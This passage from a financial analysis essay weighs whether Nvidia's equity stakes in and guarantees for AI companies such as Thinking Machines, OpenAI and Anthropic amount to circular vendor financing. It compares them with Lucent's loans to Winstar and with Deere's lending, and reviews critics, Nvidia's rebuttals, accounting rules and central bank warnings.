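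The loans gave Lucent the power to demand this deal, though they didn't make it improper. The bankruptcy court found that Lucent repeatedly threatened to stop funding Winstar. It also found that Winstar bought, on average, eight times as much from Lucent in the last month of a quarter as in other months. Some of the goods never left Lucent's warehouse.

Lucent had already corrected part of the problem itself. In November 2000, it took $125 million off its revenue for the quarter, and a month later it raised the correction to $679 million, according to IT World Canada. It settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the charges and paid a $25 million penalty for failing to cooperate with the investigation. The SEC also charged nine current and former Lucent employees and a former Winstar officer. The last settlements with Lucent's former staff came years later, including two in June 2010,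 according to the SEC's *Lucent Technologies, Inc., et al* (2010).

### Farm equipment, where supplier finance works

The tractor maker Deere & Company has lent to its customers through its own finance company since 1958. Its annual losses on these loans have usually been well under 1 percent in recent decades, and the lending earns a steady profit.

One reason is that a used tractor is easy to sell. Suppose a farmer buys one for $200,000, pays $40,000 in cash and borrows the rest over five years, repaying $32,000 of the loan each year. If the farmer stops paying after two years, he still owes $96,000. The lender could sell the tractor to another farmer for perhaps $120,000 and get all its money back. Much of the value of a half-built telephone network, by contrast, is in installation work that nobody can move to another city.

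Deere also lends to many farmers, none of whom owes enough to endanger the company. Most have worked the same land for years and can show a lender what it earns. A farmer who buys a new tractor usually has a crop to sell that autumn, whereas Jato and Winstar could not repay anything until their networks succeeded.

These protections weaken when all the borrowers get into trouble at once. In the American farm crisis of the 1980s, crop and land prices fell together, and used machinery lost value as bankrupt farms sold their equipment. Deere lost money in 1986 and 1987, when farmers bought far fewer machines, but it survived and kept lending.

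## Whether Nvidia's investments in its customers are circular

Critics of Nvidia's deals with AI companies argue that the money it invests comes back as sales. If so, Nvidia's revenue makes demand for its chips look larger than it is, because some buyers can pay only with money Nvidia invested in them. Critics also worry that Nvidia's losses would come all at once. When an AI company fails, Nvidia loses both an investment and a customer, and whatever ruined that company has probably hurt Nvidia's other customers too.

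A supplier can have one of these problems without the other. Deere sold tractors to farmers who had real work for them, but still lost money in the 1980s when crop and land prices fell together.

### The critics

The best-known critic is Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 collapse of the US housing market. In November 2025 Burry listed Nvidia among several AI companies with "suspicious revenue recognition" because of investments in their customers, according to *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*. This is more serious than a claim of inflated demand, since it implies that Nvidia may have broken accounting rules. Jim Chanos, who became famous for betting against the energy company Enron before its fraud was exposed, objected to the vendor financing and to the growing debt in the AI industry. Both men are short sellers, who make money when share prices fall,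 so they have a reason to exaggerate the risk, just as Nvidia has a reason to play it down.

The Next Web applied the charge to Thinking Machines Lab in September 2026, under the heading "Nvidia is buying its own demand", and complained that the market was pricing such deals "as growth rather than as risk". Two days after the first report of the Thinking Machines talks, Nvidia appeared as a backer of Nscale, a data center company preparing to go public. In November, *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (Foroohar, 2026) considered what would happen if Nvidia's vendor financing collapsed. The outlet that published it compared the financing to a Jenga tower.

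### A $3 billion example

Suppose Nvidia buys $3 billion of new shares in a startup, and the startup spends all of it on Nvidia systems. Xinhua puts Nvidia's latest gross margin at 74.8 percent, so the systems would cost Nvidia about $0.76 billion to supply. The table shows running totals in billions of dollars, ignoring taxes and operating expenses.

| Stage | Nvidia's net cash | Revenue | Gross profit | Recorded value of the shares |
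|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys the shares | −3.00 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| The startup buys the systems | −0.76 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| The startup fails | −0.76 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 0 |

If the startup fails, Nvidia writes off $3 billion of shares. It has already earned $2.24 billion on the sale, so its net loss is $0.76 billion, the cost of the machines. It would break even if it recovered about a quarter of its investment. A supplier with Lucent's usual 40 percent margin would lose $1.8 billion in the same failure. Nvidia can therefore afford to back much riskier customers than Lucent could. Its advantage may shrink slightly, since it expects a margin of 71 to 72 percent this quarter, according to secwatch.observer.

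Nvidia's loss is larger if racks are scarce, because it could have sold the same systems to someone else for $3 billion in cash. Backing the failed startup then leaves it $3 billion worse off than it might have been. But scarcity also weakens the claim that Nvidia is inflating demand, since other customers would have bought the systems.

The example also shows how such a deal could mislead Nvidia's shareholders. The sale adds about $1.8 billion to Nvidia's after-tax profit in the first year, while the write-off might not come until the third. If shareholders value Nvidia at 20 times its annual profit and assume that the startup will buy as much every year, the sale could add about $35 billion to Nvidia's market value. But the startup can't repeat the purchase unless it finds customers or new investors.

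Nvidia is more likely to lose many of its investments at once if the startups it funds tend to fail together. Suppose it has funded five startups, each with a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail that year is 1 in 100,000. If all five startups depend on investors staying enthusiastic about AI, the chance could be close to 1 in 10.

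### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia answered its critics in a November 2025 memo to stock analysts, which the research firm Bernstein published in full. *Nvidia Issues Memo Rebutting Skeptical Analyst* reports that Nvidia was partly responding to an online essay whose author had used AI to analyze Nvidia's accounts. The essay alleged that inventories were piling up and customers could not pay.

Nvidia responded to the objection that it was repeating Lucent's mistakes by saying that it "does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue". It wrote that its customers paid within 53 days, whereas customers with vendor financing typically pay over several years. This is a good answer to the charge that Nvidia was lending to its buyers, but a weaker one where Nvidia owns shares in the buyer, because a startup can use the money Nvidia has just invested to pay its bill within 53 days.

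Nvidia also wrote that its investments were a small fraction of its revenue and that AI startups raised most of their capital from others, according to The American Bazaar. The first point was correct at the time. Nvidia spent $4.95 billion on other companies' shares in the first nine months of that fiscal year, about 3 percent of its $147.8 billion in revenue. In the same months of 2026 it spent $58.1 billion. That was about 20 percent of revenue, assuming $80 billion in the first quarter and counting the about $212 billion from the next two.

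Nvidia can no longer call its investments small, but they could have paid for a far smaller share of its sales than that 20 percent. Some of the $58.1 billion went to companies that buy few or no chips, and the AI companies also spent money on salaries, electricity and other suppliers' hardware.

Nvidia's answer to comparisons with Enron is even more out of date. Enron hid its debts in companies it had set up for the purpose. Nvidia replied that it had no such companies and only one guarantee, on which it could lose at most $860 million, with $470 million in escrow to cover part of that. Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, by the critic Ed Zitron, quotes the reply and mocks Nvidia for raising the comparison at all. A year later, Nvidia's guarantees totaled $118 billion, about 137 times the $860 million. Nvidia disclosed them, so they don't resemble Enron's hidden debts, but they make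 the company more like Lucent. They equal about 25 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue, which is $463 billion at the latest quarter's pace. The credit Lucent had promised its customers in 1999 was 20 percent of the revenue it first reported for that year, or 28 percent without the businesses it later sold or spun off.

Nvidia is in a much stronger position than Lucent was, though. It earned $65.3 billion in one quarter, so it could pay the full $118 billion from about six months of profit. Lucent's operations were using up cash even while it reported large profits. But Nvidia's profit would probably fall in the same downturn that made its customers default.

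Most of the $118 billion is the Ohio guaranty, and its terms limit the risk. Nvidia has to pay only if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay what it owes (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *How to Read an AI Headline*). The guaranty takes effect gradually as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years. It also ends if the counterparty obtains a credit rating (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *NVIDIA, the Circle at Rest*). Nvidia would therefore stay bound for as long as the counterparty was too weak to do without the guaranty.

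Burry replied to the memo, "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron. It is clearly Cisco." Cisco, which made internet equipment, promised its customers $2.4 billion in loans during the telecom boom. It was a real, profitable business and it survived, but its customers had bought more equipment than they needed, and its shares lost more than 80 percent of their value after 2000. The comparison is fairer to Nvidia than one with Enron. It is also harder to refute, because the memo's evidence of honest accounts and prompt payment doesn't show that customers will need as many chips in three years.

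Nvidia's best defense today is that its products are scarce, so funding a customer adds few sales. But a shortage shows only that companies are able and willing to order more racks than Nvidia can make. Many of them are spending money from lenders or investors, and their orders could shrink quickly if AI products earn less than those funders expect.

### Five questions about each deal

How circular a deal is depends on more than whether the supplier has invested in the customer. The table compares Nvidia's four deals with Lucent's loans on five questions. It uses Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of data center capacity contains about $35 billion of Nvidia's products.

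| | Thinking Machines | OpenAI | Anthropic | Safe Superintelligence | Lucent's borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the purchases could the supplier's money cover? | about 9% of a gigawatt with a new $3 billion, plus the undisclosed earlier investments | about 29% under the 2025 plan; unknown for the shares Nvidia bought | about 29% of the first gigawatt | unknown | up to 100% for Winstar |
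| Is it equity or debt? | equity, as far as is known | equity, plus a guaranty of up to $105 billion | equity | equity, as far as is known | loans and guarantees |
| Does payment depend on purchases? | undisclosed | yes in the 2025 plan; apparently not for the shares | no known condition | undisclosed | yes for Winstar |
| Does the customer have outside revenue? | over $100 million a year, perhaps several hundred million | yes, a great deal | $16.8 billion in one quarter | none | often very little |
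| Can others reuse the equipment? | yes, while GPUs are in demand | the racks, yes; the Ohio site, less easily | yes | yes | only partly |

For Thinking Machines, the first answer comes from the $2.5 billion to $3 billion that Nvidia was discussing in September. At the top of that range, Nvidia's new money would cover

$3 billion ÷ $35 billion ≈ 8.6 percent

of a gigawatt's Nvidia products. Even if Nvidia had already put in another $3 billion, the total would be only 17 percent. Nvidia therefore can't create the demand for this gigawatt by itself. Other investors, lenders or cloud companies have to provide most of the $35 billion, as well as the money for the site, and they would lose it if Thinking Machines failed.

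The first purchases could still be paid for with circular money. The racks for a 50-megawatt first stage cost about $1.6 billion, so $3 billion from Nvidia would pay for them nearly twice over. If Thinking Machines bought only that stage, Nvidia's money could have covered every rack.

Money from other sources may still depend on Nvidia. Some investors may join the round because Nvidia is in it, and a cloud company may borrow against an Nvidia guarantee to buy the racks. With such a guarantee, Nvidia supplies little of the money but carries much of the risk. Comparing its investment with the price of the hardware would not account for that risk.

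Thinking Machines seems most likely to rent its machines, in which case less of Nvidia's money would return to Nvidia. A full gigawatt rents for about $9 billion a year, so $3 billion would cover four months, and the cloud company would keep part of that rent for its building, electricity and profit.

Buying shares in a customer puts less financial pressure on it than lending it money. Winstar, which had borrowed from Lucent, filed for bankruptcy after missing interest payments. Thinking Machines owes Nvidia no interest on the shares and can survive a bad year without repaying anything. In exchange, Nvidia bears more of the risk, because shareholders in a bankrupt startup usually get nothing, while Lucent had a claim on some of Winstar's assets.

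The public still doesn't know whether Nvidia's March investment in Thinking Machines depended on the startup buying Nvidia's products. If it did, the investment would work much like a discount. If it didn't, the startup could have spent the money on researchers, or even on AMD's chips, and the charge of circularity would be much weaker.

Anthropic is the clear exception on outside revenue, because its customers' payments cover a large part of its bills. Nvidia's $10 billion is about 1 percent of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in commitments, and Anthropic would almost certainly have bought Nvidia's chips without it. Safe Superintelligence has no revenue, so investors pay for every chip it uses, though it had raised over $7 billion in total and Nvidia was only one of its backers. Thinking Machines is closer to Safe Superintelligence, because its revenue is tiny compared with the cost of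 a gigawatt.

OpenAI has plenty of outside revenue. Nvidia's risk from OpenAI comes mainly from the Ohio guaranty, which someone looking only at Nvidia's shares in the company would miss.

The racks are better security than a half-built telephone network. A cloud company can rent a GPU to a new customer without moving it, and Nvidia wrote in its memo that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still in heavy use, though critics had claimed that such chips keep their value for only two or three years. But Nvidia's evidence comes from a period of shortage, when even old chips find users. One failed startup would hardly affect rental prices, but if several large customers failed at once, their GPUs would all come onto the market when few companies wanted more.

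### How Nvidia has to account for the money

As with Lucent's loans, US accounting rules let a supplier record a sale to a customer it has funded if it expects the customer to pay. The supplier must also record the true price.

A supplier that pays a customer must normally subtract the payment from its revenue, as it would a discount, unless the payment is for something of value. In practice, this can include shares bought at a fair price. Suppose a startup buys $3 billion of systems, and Nvidia pays $3 billion for shares in the startup that are worth $2.4 billion. The extra $0.6 billion is in effect a discount on the systems, so Nvidia should record only $2.4 billion of revenue. If Nvidia couldn't reasonably estimate what the shares were worth, it would generally have to subtract the whole $3 billion.

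The price of a startup's shares therefore affects Nvidia's revenue as well as its return. The best evidence that a price is fair is that an independent investor pays it too. If Accel leads the new Thinking Machines round and buys at the same price as Nvidia, Nvidia will have a strong argument that it didn't overpay. Nobody outside the two companies knows whether Nvidia had such evidence in March.

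The supplier also has to treat contracts with one customer as a single deal if it negotiated them as a package at about the same time. This rule stops it from overpaying in one contract and recording an inflated sale in another. The same team of lawyers represented Thinking Machines in both the partnership and the investment, so if Thinking Machines was the buyer, Nvidia's accountants would at least have had to consider the two together.

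The analysis is harder if a cloud company buys the racks and rents them to Thinking Machines. The rule also covers payments to companies that buy the supplier's products from its customer, but it is less clear how it applies to a startup that only rents time on them.

Burry's accusation would need evidence that Nvidia overpaid for shares, expected customers not to pay, or made hidden promises like Lucent's, not just that it invested in a buyer. But some customers' accounts connect Nvidia's shareholdings with its sales. *NVIDIA, A Little Bit of Money In* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines three companies that buy Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and an unstated amount of cash in Nebius. The third company, IREN, counted the shares in its deal as part of the recorded cost of its machines, which suggests that it regarded the shares and the hardware as parts of one exchange.

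When a startup's new funding round raises the recorded value of Nvidia's stake, the gain counts toward Nvidia's pre-tax profit but not toward its revenue or operating profit, the profit from the business itself. If the startup does badly, Nvidia has to write the shares down. If Nvidia has significant influence over the startup, which accountants usually presume at 20 percent of the votes, it would instead record its share of the startup's losses every quarter.

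Such gains can't explain much of Nvidia's recent profit. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) gives an operating profit of $77.5 billion for the latest quarter. At a 21 percent tax rate, Nvidia's net income of $65.3 billion implies a pre-tax profit of $82.7 billion, so gains on shares and interest together probably came to no more than about $5 billion.

The gains could become more noticeable now that Anthropic is a public company, because owners of listed shares generally have to revalue them each quarter. In early December, Nvidia's paper gain on its November purchase was roughly $4.5 billion. If the share price held until the quarter ended in January, Nvidia would include that gain in its pre-tax profit for the quarter, even though it couldn't yet sell the shares freely.

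### Warnings from central banks

People the US Federal Reserve surveyed for its financial stability report said that a turn in sentiment toward AI could cause large losses in public and private markets, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). In November 2025, the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, stressed that the AI boom lacked the typical warning signs of the dot-com bubble. Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, said that AI funding did not resemble the risks that had led to the Great Recession, but both officials thought some features of the boom needed watching, Treasury Today reported.

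A year later, the Fed's staff described the problem in terms much closer to the critics'. They wrote that GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of GPUs that smaller companies use as loan collateral, and that GPU makers and large cloud companies often invest in the same borrowers. They called this pattern "circular financing", according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*. They concluded that these large companies could have much more to lose in a downturn than their balance sheets show. But they noted that the cloud companies' strong cash flow had reduced their need to borrow, at least until this year.

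The Fed's November 2026 report was the first in at least two years with a section on borrowing for data centers. Fed staff counted more than $3 trillion of leases, purchase contracts and guarantees that seven companies, including Nvidia, do not show as debt on their balance sheets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Michael Barr, another Fed governor, warned that falling prices could lead to further falls because "it is hard to know where risk resides". The Fed also asked 23 people in banking and investment about the main risks to the financial system, and 20 of them (87 percent) named AI, up from 50 percent in May.

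The $3 trillion total is, by itself, weak evidence of circular financing. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt it from the seven companies' filings and found $1.14 trillion of leases that had not yet begun and $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts. Guarantees for other companies came to only $115 billion, or about 4 percent. Nvidia signed the Ohio guaranty in August, after the date of those figures. Including it brings the guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7 percent, and Nvidia is responsible for nearly half of them. The sums are also maximums, and the companies may never have to pay many of them. Most of the $3 trillion consists of commitments that large companies made to meet their own expected needs, and they could have misjudged those needs even if the financing is not circular.

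European Central Bank (ECB) officials have focused on the wider AI boom. In a speech on November 16, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić pointed to record borrowing and financing arrangements that outsiders find hard to understand (Colliander, *ECB varnar*, 2026). Two days later, the ECB compared the boom with the dot-com bubble and suggested that the wave of large stock market listings could signal late-stage exuberance (Euronews, *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble*, 2026). The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* also says that the financial risks of AI construction go beyond overpriced shares and may include lasting structural changes.

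Nvidia's guarantees help borrowers only while lenders trust Nvidia's credit. In late November the rating agency S&P warned that it might lower Nvidia's AA rating within 90 days. According to Faisal (2026), in *S&P Puts Nvidia's Credit Rating on Downgrade Watch*, the agency acted because it doubted the board's oversight after Huang resigned and then returned as chief executive, not because of circular financing. S&P expected any downgrade to be one notch at most, which would still leave Nvidia a very safe borrower.

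### Regulators and the missing evidence

Competition authorities have a different concern, which is that a supplier that invests in its customers might use its influence to keep them from buying a rival's products, even if the sales are real and paid for. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investors' own cloud services. Those terms are more openly circular than anything Nvidia and Thinking Machines have announced. The study did not cover Nvidia's investments, and AMD's stake in Thinking Machines makes it harder to argue that Nvidia has shut out its main rival there.

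AiSeek's machine-written summary also mentions an SEC accounting investigation of Nvidia but doesn't give the investigation's subject. Even if the summary is right, the investigation may have nothing to do with customers that Nvidia has funded.

The main question is how much Nvidia's investments add to its sales, and good evidence on this is hard to find. Filings show the size of its commitments, but not how many GPUs a startup would have bought without its money. A researcher could compare startups that Nvidia funded with similar ones it turned down, but would need purchase records that private companies don't publish. The comparison might still mislead, because Nvidia probably prefers to invest in startups that were going to buy a lot of GPUs anyway.
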